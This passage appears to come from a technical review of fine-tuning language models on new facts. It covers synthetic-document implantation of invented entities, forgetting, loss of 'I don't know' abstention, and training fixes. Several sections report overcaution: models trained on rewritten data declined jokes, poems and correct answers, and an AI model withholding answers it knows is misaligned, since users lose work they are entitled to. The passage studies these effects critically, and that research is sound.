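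Nutter and colleagues found larger effects. In Qwen3-14B, separation from invented entities fell from 0.87 to 0.31, and one group of fine-tuned models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Truth probes also showed a loss of separation, but mainly because real entities looked less real, not because invented ones looked more real. The two measures therefore differ on how the distinction weakened. The sentence test also doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer, so a higher p(e) doesn't establish that the model would answer questions about an invented entity.

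The timing of the training seems to matter a good deal. When Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on the documents and instruction-tuned it afterwards, it treated the entities in the documents as real, with almost no drift. They also tried grafting, which needs less compute. It trains a LoRA add-on on the base model and then attaches it to the existing chat model. In Qwen3-14B, grafting kept separation at 0.70 instead of 0.31, and the model treated the entities as real just as strongly. But grafting can weaken other effects of the training. In Llama 3.3 70B, the score for the intended behaviour was 42.5 out of 100 with grafting and 74.6 without it.

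### Facts that a model recalls but doesn't use

People who use synthetic document fine-tuning report a different failure, in which a model gives the implanted fact when asked about it directly but ignores it during a task where it should matter. For example, a model might correctly say that European regulators prefer cautious programming, then rewrite a company's code without taking this into account.

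Slocum and colleagues found that models use implanted claims in related tasks, but they wrote those tasks around each claim. A request for smart-oven software, for example, is a strong reminder of baking temperatures. A long task with many other details gives a weaker cue. Zhao and colleagues' models did badly on reasoning problems that never named the person whose details they needed.

Practitioners have tried several remedies:

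| Remedy | Reported benefit | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the tag at the start of each document | The fact comes up more readily | It may also come up in unrelated conversations |
| Leave out the ordinary web pages | The same | The same, and the model may find it easier to identify the fact as implanted |
| Write documents about the kind of task the model will face | Large improvements in some projects | New documents for each kind of task |
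| Put the task's own prompt before each document | The largest improvement | Some models began to write like web documents and became much worse assistants |
| Go through fewer documents three times, with the same total number of tokens | Better recall and use in several projects | Less variety |

These are observations from practitioners' own projects, not controlled comparisons, and the results varied between models. The people who reported the remedy in the fourth row largely stopped using it because it was unreliable. They also found that some models trained on synthetic documents failed to end their replies properly and trailed off into gibberish. This happened in 2% to 10% of replies from one large open model.

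Controlled experiments support part of the advice about tags. Slocum and colleagues found that tags and web pages made models less likely to mention the implanted claim where it didn't belong. In Nutter and colleagues' experiments, adding tags weakened the intended behaviour by about 13 points out of 100, but also cut the average p(e) for invented entities from 59% to 28%. A developer who drops the tag so that a model will use what it learned about Venstrand may also make the model more likely to treat other invented musicians as real.

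## Does learning new facts weaken the habit of admitting ignorance?

Fine-tuning a chat model on new facts can make it forget old ones and give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. It can also make the model stop abstaining and invent answers to questions it used to decline.

Suppose a model learns that Orla Venstrand, an invented musician, plays the hurdy-gurdy. It has lost its abstention if it now says that another invented musician plays the violin, where it used to say that it had no information. This differs from forgetting, which would be naming the wrong composer when asked who wrote *Carmen*, a question it used to answer correctly.

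Researchers often call both forgetting and lost abstention "hallucination", but a single test can't measure both. Forgetting affects questions the model could answer correctly before it was trained on the new facts, while lost abstention affects questions it couldn't. Base models can also forget facts, but they rarely abstain even before this training.

### Learning unknown facts makes a model forget

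In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, researchers at the Technion and Google measured forgetting in PaLM 2-S, a base model. They first graded how reliably the model answered questions about simple facts, such as where somebody was born. They asked each question using ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

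| Grade | Most likely answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with all ten prompts | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Right at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions with their correct answers, varied the share of Unknown questions from none to all, and tested the model on other questions. Because the training data contained none of the test answers, a drop in accuracy meant that the model had become worse at giving answers it already had.

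The model learned the known examples quickly and the Unknown ones slowly, much as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi later found with catalogue numbers. Training on one known example probably also helps the model learn the next, while an Unknown example requires a new association that training on the others does little to build.

This difference in speed determined when the damage appeared. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown examples from the data made hardly any difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and the Unknown ones were very harmful. In the worst case, with only Unknown facts in the training data, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point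 to 55.8%.

A simple formula described the pattern well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

Here k is the share of the training data made up of Known examples that the model has learned, and u is the same share for Unknown examples. If half the data is Unknown, learning all the Unknown examples should lower the score by about 4 points (8.3 × 0.5), and the measured drop was 4.2.

Stopping training early is good advice for teaching a model a format or a task, but it doesn't help with teaching it about Venstrand, because training ends before the model has learned most of the new facts.

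### The price of "I don't know" labels

The same researchers also replaced the answers to the Unknown questions, which made up half the training set, with "I don't know". They reported how many test questions the model then answered and how many of those answers were right. The last two columns below follow from those figures.

| Training | Answered | Right, among answered | Right, among all | Wrong, among all |
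|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, stopped early | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Correct answers, 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" labels, stopped early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" labels, 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

The new labels more than halved the number of wrong answers, and longer training no longer made the remaining answers less accurate. But they also reduced the share of all questions that the model answered correctly from 43.0% to 36.3%. Some of this drop probably came from unwarranted abstentions on questions that the other model answered correctly. Relabelling also prevents the model from learning the new facts, since it never sees them.

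### Forgetting less while learning the same facts

A model can learn new facts with much less forgetting. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested them on other HighlyKnown facts of the same four kinds, such as the capitals of places. They use "hallucination" only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before.

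In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. A copy trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the drop.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss with self-distillation, which uses an earlier copy of the model to hold the later one in place:

1. Train the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format.
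2. Save a frozen copy of it, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on all the facts, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions.

The loss in the third step is

loss = (ordinary next-token loss) + λ × KL(teacher ‖ model).

The KL term is Σ P_teacher(v) ln[P_teacher(v) / P_model(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary and averaged over the positions in the text. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and doubled all the logits before comparing them, which gives more weight to the most likely tokens.

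With this penalty, accuracy on the test facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. In the two larger models, final accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower with ordinary fine-tuning than in the copy trained only on known facts, and 2 to 3 points lower with self-distillation. The benefit was larger for facts the model had known less firmly. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 58% with self-distillation.

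The penalty works even though it pulls against learning the new facts, which the teacher doesn't know. It worked equally well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, but not when it covered 76 random ones. It seems to matter that the model keeps assigning probability to the same plausible alternatives while the ordinary loss raises the probability of the correct answer.

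Methods that restrict changes to the weights did much worse than self-distillation, which left accuracy on the test facts at 91%. Pulling the weights back towards their saved values left accuracy at 81%, and the best LoRA setting left it at 83%, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Training only the attention layers also prevented forgetting. The model learned the question format and kept 93.1% accuracy on the test facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. An appendix to the paper states that training all the attention weights is not enough to prevent forgetting, but the paper's results contradict this. The method suits a developer who wants to change how a model replies without adding facts from the training examples, so it would not work for teaching the model about Venstrand.

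Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-tuning dataset that contains facts only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. But the test had only 229 questions, and accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning ended just 2.6 points below where it started.

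### Similar names cause most of the forgetting

There are several possible reasons why learning new facts makes a model forget old ones. The behavioural explanation, which follows Schulman's argument, is that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to answer without relying on its knowledge. The capacity explanation is that the model runs out of room to store facts. Kaplan and colleagues favour a third explanation, that new facts interfere with old facts about similar names.

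To compare these explanations, they taught Qwen which countries various invented places are in, and changed only the kind of name. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two intermediate kinds mixed name parts with random ones. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal activity for these names was to its activity for real cities.

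| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like, such as "Bergadena" | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Training on a million new facts caused 39 points of forgetting when the places had name-like names, but no more than 4 when they had random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Replacing the answers, which were country names, with invented names or random identifiers made little difference, so the forgetting depended on the names of the places and not on the answers.

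Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each name x has a list of numbers k_x, called its key, and each answer y has a direction u_y. The score of an answer is u_y · W k_x, where W stands for everything the network has stored. One training step on a new fact, with name j and answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old name h by

η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h).

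Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer direction, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the model's keys for the new name and the old one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to that overlap.

Suppose each new fact about Greece would raise the score of "Greece" by 0.5 for a name with complete overlap. If the overlap with Milan is 0.7, each fact raises the score of "Greece" for Milan by 0.35. If "Italy" starts 3 points ahead, nine such facts would make the model place Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, it would take more than 60.

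In practice the new facts point to many countries, so their effects partly cancel out. The paper therefore predicts that forgetting grows with S = Σ (k_j · k_h)², the sum of the squared overlaps between each new name and the old one. S correctly ranks the four kinds of name in the table by how much forgetting occurs.

The formula doesn't work if one inserts the measured similarities directly and compares different numbers of facts. A million random identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places give at most 10,000, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. The similarity scores may include a large, harmless component that all names share. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a way to predict orderings, not amounts, and it should be used only for that.

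The experiment is still strong evidence against a purely behavioural explanation of forgetting. In every condition, the model was trained to answer the same number of questions whose answers it couldn't have known. If this training were the main cause, names like "Loc_fcfb46ee" should have caused about as much forgetting as names like "Bergadena". However, the model may have learned to guess only when a name looks like those in its training data, which would also produce a gradual pattern.

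Measurements of the model's internal activity make interference a more likely explanation. The activity for the names of real places shifted by about 5% when the model learned the question format. The shift grew to about 11% only when the new names resembled real ones and the training used no self-distillation.

One earlier result is harder to explain by overlap. In the PaLM experiment, training on Unknown facts also reduced accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training data, although by less than half as much. Learning where places are, for instance, could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge. Similar names might also interfere across different kinds of question, but Kaplan and colleagues tested only the kinds they had trained on.

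More importantly for abstention, they tested only questions that the model could answer before training. A model that had learned to answer everything would lose no points on such a test, because it should answer every question. So although the results are evidence against the behavioural explanation of forgetting, they don't show whether learning new facts teaches a model to guess when it should abstain.

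### Chat models can lose their abstention quickly

*SEAT* tested abstention directly in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Researchers from Cambridge and Meta fine-tuned each model on one of three sets of questions and answers. One had 400 questions about invented contracts, another had 4,000 about invented authors, and the third covered news from the first half of 2025. They trained until the models reproduced the answers almost perfectly.

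The researchers then asked both models 187 questions about other invented things, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq". Both models had abstained appropriately on such questions before the training. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the abstention rate was 0% for both models on all three datasets. With LoRA, it was between 0% and 15%, as judged by people.

The human judges counted a reply only if it clearly admitted ignorance and also referred to what the question was about, so a plain "I don't know" would have failed. But this strict standard can't explain the collapse after full fine-tuning, because a simpler search for common phrases of ignorance also found none.

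The fine-tuned models also abstained less on subjects unlike those in the training data. In one example, the researchers asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025 (it was Pope Francis). The original model said it wasn't aware of any announcement. After full fine-tuning on the invented contracts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and after LoRA training on the same contracts, "Ringo Starr's".

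Full fine-tuning on the contracts also changed the model's internal activity. In the original Llama, a two-dimensional plot of the activity at the end of each question separated well-known facts from invented ones. After fine-tuning, questions about the untaught authors looked the same as those about familiar facts. The model may have lost the ability to distinguish unfamiliar facts from familiar ones, or it may still have detected the unfamiliar names in earlier layers and answered anyway. The plot can't show which, because it uses the last layer, where activity largely reflects the reply the model is about to give.

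In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, very little training removed abstention. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on different numbers of facts, all written as questions with short answers, and tested it on 21,036 questions. In some runs they added HighlyKnown facts to the new ones.

| Facts in the training data | Test questions declined |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3,189 |
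| 1 new | 758 |
| 1 new and 1 known | 816 |
| 1 new and 10 known | 0 |
| 10 new | 0 |
| 10 new and 100 known | 5 |
| 100 new | 1 |

Training on a single new fact removed about three quarters of the abstentions, and training on ten removed all of them. Each run made ten passes through the data in batches of 16, so the run with ten facts probably made only about ten weight updates.

In the fourth row of the table, adding ten facts that the model already knew reduced abstention as much as teaching it ten new ones. This suggests that the novelty of the facts isn't the only cause. Training the model to give a short answer to every question, with no "I don't know" among the examples, may be enough to weaken abstention. A run with known facts alone would test this better, but the reported abstention figures don't include one.

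These runs used a high learning rate, 100 times the LoRA rate in *SEAT*, and some of them damaged the model in other ways. After training on ten new facts, the model answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times. This resembles the single "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues expect for unfamiliar questions. A lower rate might have preserved more abstention.

Losing its abstention did little to make the model more useful, because the original model had been withholding few right answers. After training on ten new facts, the model went from never right to right with all ten test prompts on 111 questions, but the original model had declined only about 23 of these. It went from always right to never right on 409 others. The figure of 23 may be too low, because the damage from training could have hidden some correct answers that the original model was withholding.

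### Protecting abstention during training

The method proposed in *SEAT* has two parts. It freezes a random 80% of the model's weights, and it penalizes the model for changing its replies about names that aren't in the training data. For each training example, the researchers made a copy with the subject's name replaced by a random invented one. They then minimized

loss = (ordinary loss on the new facts) + γ × KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model),

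with the KL term calculated on the renamed copies and γ set to 1.

Suppose one training example asks what Orla Venstrand plays, and its copy asks the same about "Velka Dorrun". The original model abstains on the copy with probability 97%. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat abstaining and answering as the only two outcomes. If the fine-tuned model abstains with probability only 10%, the penalty is

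0.97 × ln(0.97/0.10) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.90) ≈ 2.1.

If the model still abstains with probability 95%, the penalty is about 0.005. Training can therefore freely raise the score of "hurdy-gurdy" for Venstrand, but not the score of "violin" for everyone else.

With both parts in place, the models abstained on 95% to 100% of the questions about other invented things, according to human judges, and still reproduced the learned facts almost perfectly. Each part also helped on its own. In Llama trained on the contracts, freezing weights alone kept abstention at 81%, the penalty alone at 63%, and the two together at 95%. The next best method, which mixed in an equal number of unfamiliar questions answered with abstentions, reached 49% to 81%.

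The test questions often contained a word such as "imaginary", which makes abstaining easier. The researchers therefore also took models trained on the contracts and asked them about the invented authors, and vice versa. The models still abstained at least 91% of the time. They also answered 99% of well-known factual questions correctly, so they weren't declining everything.

However, they measured learning only on the training questions, by how many words of the reply matched the right answer. The penalty teaches the model to treat Venstrand as an exception to its usual abstention. It is unclear whether the exception would still apply if a user worded the question differently. If it didn't, this method would preserve abstention on other musicians, but the model would sometimes abstain on questions about Venstrand that it should answer.

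Self-distillation uses a similar penalty, but it may not protect abstention in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues apply the penalty to the training facts, and their teacher model was already trained to answer 8,000 questions. If about ten such examples can remove a chat model's abstention, the teacher may have little abstention left to preserve. The penalty in *SEAT* instead compares the model with the original chat model, on names unfamiliar to both.

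### Separate add-ons for facts and skills

Another approach is to keep the new facts apart from the part of the model that learns how to answer. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, call their version of this Prereq-Tune. It is meant to solve the problem that Schulman described, and it uses two LoRA add-ons:

1. Train a "knowledge" add-on on paraphrased statements of every fact that the later examples will need.
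2. Freeze it, attach a second "skill" add-on, and train only the second one to answer questions or write biographies.
3. Remove the knowledge add-on and use the model with the skill add-on alone.

In the second step, the model has already learned the answers, so the training does not reward making them up. Liu and colleagues strengthen this effect by using fictional people. They train several knowledge add-ons that contain different facts about the same person, then train one skill add-on to give the answer that matches whichever knowledge add-on is in use. Memorizing a single answer no longer works, so the skill add-on has to rely on the facts stored in the rest of the model.

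The test used Llama 3 8B, a base model. After training only on invented biographies, the model wrote biographies of real people in which 45.3% of the claims were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. With the same invented biographies but without the first step, the figure was only 15.4%. The gain was much smaller on short questions, where accuracy was 47.9% compared with 46.4%.

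The separation also worked for facts absent from the skill add-on's training. One new knowledge add-on described the invented Mira Telka as an astrophysicist, and another as an architect. On questions about invented people like her, the model's answers matched the attached add-on about 95% of the time. A developer could likewise teach a model about Venstrand by attaching a knowledge add-on about her and leaving the skill add-on unchanged.

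Liu and colleagues extended the method to abstention by leaving some facts out of a knowledge add-on and making "I don't know" the correct reply to questions about them. They compared this with attaching "I don't know" to real questions that the model couldn't answer:

| Outcome | Labels on real questions | Prereq-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to questions the model knows | 53.2% | 54.9% |
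| Abstentions on questions the model knows | 35.5% | 33.6% |
| Abstentions on questions it doesn't know | 85.3% | 85.6% |

The improvement is slight, and the model still declined to answer a third of the questions it could answer correctly. The experiment also trained abstention into a base model that had none. It doesn't show whether a chat model would keep its existing abstention after learning new facts, or whether the model would still abstain on questions about other musicians when an add-on about Venstrand is attached to it.

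### Why does the default block some facts and disappear in other cases?

The results on lost abstention seem to conflict with the idea that a chat model may deny knowing a fact it has been taught. If ten short examples can remove a model's habit of abstaining, that habit seems unlikely to survive training on Venstrand's biography and keep the model from answering.

The most plausible explanation for the loss of abstention is the format of the training data. The models that stopped abstaining had trained on questions followed directly by answers. Each example makes an answer more likely at the start of the reply, where "Sorry" or "I don't" would otherwise appear. A biography contains no reply, so training on it can affect the start of a reply only indirectly. Training on biographies could therefore leave the model abstaining by default, and also fail to make the new fact available in chat.

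Slocum and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After training on thousands of documents about recent events, their models declined questions about those events less than half as often as before. This was a much smaller drop than in *SEAT*, where the rate fell to zero. However, their model was much larger than the one in *SEAT*, their training differed in many other ways, and their questions were about the facts they had taught.

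The number of facts probably matters too, but mainly when it is very small. In the LoRA experiments on Llama 3.1, the model still abstained sometimes after learning one new fact but never after learning ten, with about the same number of updates. A developer who teaches a model only about Venstrand is at the low end of this range, so the model may keep some of its default abstention.

Longer training might also weaken the default of admitting ignorance. The PaLM experiment shows that forgetting depends heavily on training length, but it used a base model, which has no such default to lose. *SEAT* measured abstention only at the end of training, and in the LoRA experiments the runs with hundreds of facts also had many more updates. Neither study shows how abstention changes during a run.

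| Possible reason | Comparison that bears on it | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data format | Zhao and colleagues trained models on articles, questions and other formats | They measured accuracy, not abstention |
| Number of facts | *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*: 1 to 500 new facts, with abstentions counted | All the training data were questions with short answers |
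| Training length | *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*: early stopping against 50 passes | The model was a base model with no chat training |

A direct test would train copies of one chat model on the same invented facts, written as documents for some copies and as questions for others, and count abstentions at several points during training. The test questions would need to cover both people in the training data and people absent from it. None of these experiments does all of this, and none produced a model that both abstains on a taught fact and guesses about untaught people.

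If format is the main reason, combining the two kinds of data could cause a different problem. Suppose a developer trains a chat model on Venstrand's biography and then on a few dozen questions and answers about other people. The questions could stop the model from abstaining by default without making it any better at recalling that Venstrand plays the hurdy-gurdy. Instead of saying that it has no information about her, the model would then wrongly say that she plays the violin.

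## Can better fine-tuning data reduce unwarranted abstention?

Training a chat model on "I don't know" examples makes it guess less, but it usually also makes it abstain on questions it used to answer correctly. Researchers have tried to limit this by changing which questions are paired with "I don't know", how much weight each example gets in training, and how they determine which questions the model can answer. Most of these methods reduce wrong answers, but the evidence that they reduce unwarranted abstention is more mixed.

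The simplest method, a version of R-Tuning, replaces the answer with "I don't know" on every training question the model gets wrong. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut a model's accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

### Why simple labels overshoot

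Zhu and colleagues attribute unwarranted abstention to two conflicts in the training data. One is that similar questions can get opposite labels. Suppose a model answers "Chicago" when asked which city O'Hare International Airport is in, and gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport. The O'Hare example keeps its answer, but the other example is labeled "I don't know" because that airport is in Rockford. The two questions produce much the same internal activity in the model, so training on one also affects how it answers the other.

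Suppose the model can't tell five such questions apart, and the training data pairs one with its answer and the other four with "I don't know", the same 1:4 ratio that Zhu and colleagues used. The loss is lowest when the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 80% on all five, so a model that always picks its most likely reply will decline the O'Hare question too. This is the "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues describe, applied to a question the model could answer.

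The other conflict is that a label can become wrong during training. For example, a model asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United" at first answers 1, so the example is labeled "I don't know". Partway through fine-tuning, the model would answer 3, which is correct. If its chance of giving that answer has risen from 30% to 60%, every further pass through the data trains it to abstain on a question it would usually get right.

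To see how common this is, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct only on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, then retested it on MMLU. The probability of the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 50%. However, even a rise from 20% to 21% would count, so far fewer than 69% of the labels may have become wrong.

Their remedy, called CRaFT, filters the data before the real training:

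1. Sample ten answers to each question. Record how many are right and how similar they are to each other, as a measure of certainty. (For multiple-choice questions, use the probabilities of the options.)
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions it answers most correctly and certainly, then test the copy on all the questions.
3. Among the questions that the original model usually got wrong, drop any on which the copy did as well or better.
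4. Give "I don't know" to the least certain of the remaining wrong questions. Keep the correct answers to the most certain of the right ones.
5. Fine-tune the original model on this smaller set.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct after training on TriviaQA, as percentages of all questions. The rest are abstentions.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: wrong |
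|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.2 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| Original model, with a prompt that allows "I don't know" | 53.9 | 20.8 | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Simple labels | 45.4 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 19.0 | 27.5 |

Across two models and four test sets, training with CRaFT led to fewer wrong answers than training with simple labels in seven of eight comparisons, but also to fewer right answers in the same seven. These results don't show that CRaFT cures excessive abstention, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a cure. It does seem to help models choose which questions to decline. On TriviaQA, the CRaFT model gave 1.9 points fewer right answers and 2.3 points fewer wrong ones. Because 77% of the answers from the model trained with simple labels were right, declining more questions at random would have removed mostly right answers.

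Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues use the score

c − w × (c₀ / w₀),

where c and w are the percentages of right and wrong answers after training, and c₀ and w₀ are the percentages before it. On TriviaQA, a wrong answer therefore costs about 2 points, and CRaFT beats simple labels by 21.5 to 18.8, while the original model scores 0. If a wrong answer cost 1 point, CRaFT would score 32.6, simple labels 32.2 and the original model 33.6.

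Another weakness of CRaFT's filter is that it discards questions the model gets wrong with high certainty, which may include the one about Rockford. If it does, this removes the conflict with O'Hare, but the model gets no training to stop saying "Chicago".

### Weighting examples by how well the model knows them

Simple labels make no allowance for facts that a model gets right only some of the time. The knowledge-weighted fine-tuning in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* does. The model answers each training question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time, and a second model judges the answers. If k of the five are right, the example gets the weight

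w = (k + 1) / 6.

A fact that the model always gets right counts six times as much as one it never gets right. For a fact it never gets right, the training reply is the correct answer followed by a special "I don't know" marker. The fine-tuned model therefore always gives an answer but marks the low-confidence ones. A user can read a marked answer, or software can hide it and treat it as an abstention.

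The researchers mainly used Llama 3.2 3B, a base model, and trained it on sets of general, medical and science questions. They compared it with R-Tuning, adapted to use the same marker:

| | General (HaluEval) | Medical (MedQA) | Science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers marked, R-Tuning | 50% | 75% | 44% |
| Right answers marked, knowledge-weighted | 11% | 22% | 4% |
| Wrong answers marked, R-Tuning | 90% | 90% | 74% |
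| Wrong answers marked, knowledge-weighted | 56% | 51% | 22% |

This is a large reduction in unwarranted abstention, but the model also left many more wrong answers unmarked. On the science questions, it failed to mark 78% of its errors.

Much of the reduction comes from the weights. With equal weights, the model marked 22%, 42% and 8% of its correct answers, about twice as many as with the knowledge-based weights. This may be partly because the knowledge-based weights reduce training on the marker. On HaluEval, 48% of the training examples include the marker, but they receive only about 19% of the total weight.

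Putting the marker after the answer also helps. On HaluEval, the model marked 11% of its right answers when the marker came last and 27% when it came first. A model that writes its answer first can use that answer to judge whether it knows the fact. It can't do this with an ordinary "I don't know", which comes at the start of a reply.

### Removing doubtful labels

Lucky guesses and badly formatted answers both produce misleading labels. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, look for such labels in the model's internal activity. Nguyen and colleagues' policy also reads internal activity, but it uses it to decide whether to answer a question, while this method, called GeoDe, uses it to choose training data:

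1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A simple classifier learns to predict from the internal activity at the end of each question whether the answer will be right.
2. The classifier examines the other 77,000 or so training questions. Its boundary between "known" and "unknown" is where w · x + b = 0, with x the activity and w and b learned numbers. A question's distance from the boundary is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖.
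3. The researchers keep only the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary. Those on the known side keep their correct answers, and the others get "I don't know".
4. The original model trains on this quarter.

An and colleagues call the region near the boundary the "gray zone". For the questions closest to the boundary, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.6, barely better than guessing.

They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and counted a question as known if the original model had answered it correctly. Their answering score combines how many known questions the model still gets right with how many of its answers are right. Their abstention score combines how many unknown questions it declines with how many of its abstentions are on unknown questions. The results for Llama were:

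| Method | TriviaQA: answering | TriviaQA: abstention | Natural Questions: answering | Natural Questions: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 77.3 | 71.6 | 47.0 | 78.1 |
| Labels from the classifier, no filter | 78.8 | 72.8 | 51.6 | 79.1 |
| GeoDe | 80.9 | 73.7 | 54.0 | 78.4 |

GeoDe improved both scores on TriviaQA for Qwen and Llama, so it did more than change how often the models answered. But the gains are modest, and a simpler filter achieved about half of them. Training Qwen only on questions for which ten sampled answers were all correct or all wrong gave a combined TriviaQA score of 76.2, compared with 75.0 for R-Tuning and 77.6 for GeoDe.

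GeoDe did less well when the prompt included a document that contained the answer. The original model got 71.2% of these questions right. After GeoDe training, it got 51.5% right and 9.2% wrong, and declined the other 39%. R-Tuning led to fewer abstentions (27%) and more right answers (61.0%). A version of GeoDe that used activity from the end of the answer got 55.8% right. A developer who plans to put Venstrand's biography in the prompt should test whether the trained model declines questions that the biography answers.

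### Rewriting instruction data to match the model's knowledge

Real instruction data contain few tidy trivia questions. One reply may include a dozen facts, some of which the base model knows and some of which it doesn't. *Stick to What You Know* proposes a method called Recall Rewrite that edits such replies claim by claim:

1. A stronger model splits the reply into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that depends on factual knowledge.
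2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if answers to at least two questions support it and answers to no more than two contradict it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the reply without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it writes a refusal.

For example, one reply stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen3 4B answered all ten times with 27%, which is roughly dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewriting therefore removed the claim, even though it is true, and left the rest of the reply unchanged.

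The researchers applied this to 3,467 conversations written by volunteers, at a cost of about $44. They then trained Qwen3 4B on the results and asked it for 500 biographies and 500 descriptions of other things:

| | Biographies: ordinary data | Biographies: rewritten data | Other topics: ordinary data | Other topics: rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests declined | 4 | 252 | 2 | 55 |
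| Share of claims that were correct | 36.0% | 56.2% | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| Number of correct claims | 5,061 | 2,561 | 8,059 | 6,157 |

Most of the abstentions on biographies seem warranted. For 224 of the 252 people, under 40% of what the ordinary model wrote was true. On other topics, 8 of the 55 abstentions were on subjects the ordinary model described mostly correctly. One was Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, about which all 21 of the model's claims were right.

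A second experiment provides better evidence for Schulman's argument that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. The researchers trained three copies of a model on the same prompts, each with 302 "I don't know" replies, but varied the factual claims in the other replies. The copy trained on only known claims declined 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 for the copy trained on equal numbers of known and unknown claims and 4 for the copy trained on only unknown claims. The "I don't know" replies therefore had little effect unless the other replies contained only known claims. However, the replies with only unknown claims were somewhat shorter, and the experiment used only one model.

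The rewriting also introduced the withholding mistake that Schulman warned about. It replaced some replies with refusals even though it had found nothing unknown in them, including the answer to a logic puzzle about pizza. It also paired requests, such as one for a funny joke, with refusals. The model trained on the rewritten data then declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing.

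A milder method, UNIT, removes claims that the base model gives a low probability. It raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 36% to 45%, while producing only 3 abstentions and almost as many correct claims as ordinary training. It would suit a developer who worries more about unwarranted abstention than about the remaining errors.

### A special token for "I don't know"

Another approach avoids labelling whole questions. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add a new token to the vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's most likely next token is wrong, part of the training target moves from the right token to the new one. The size of that part is

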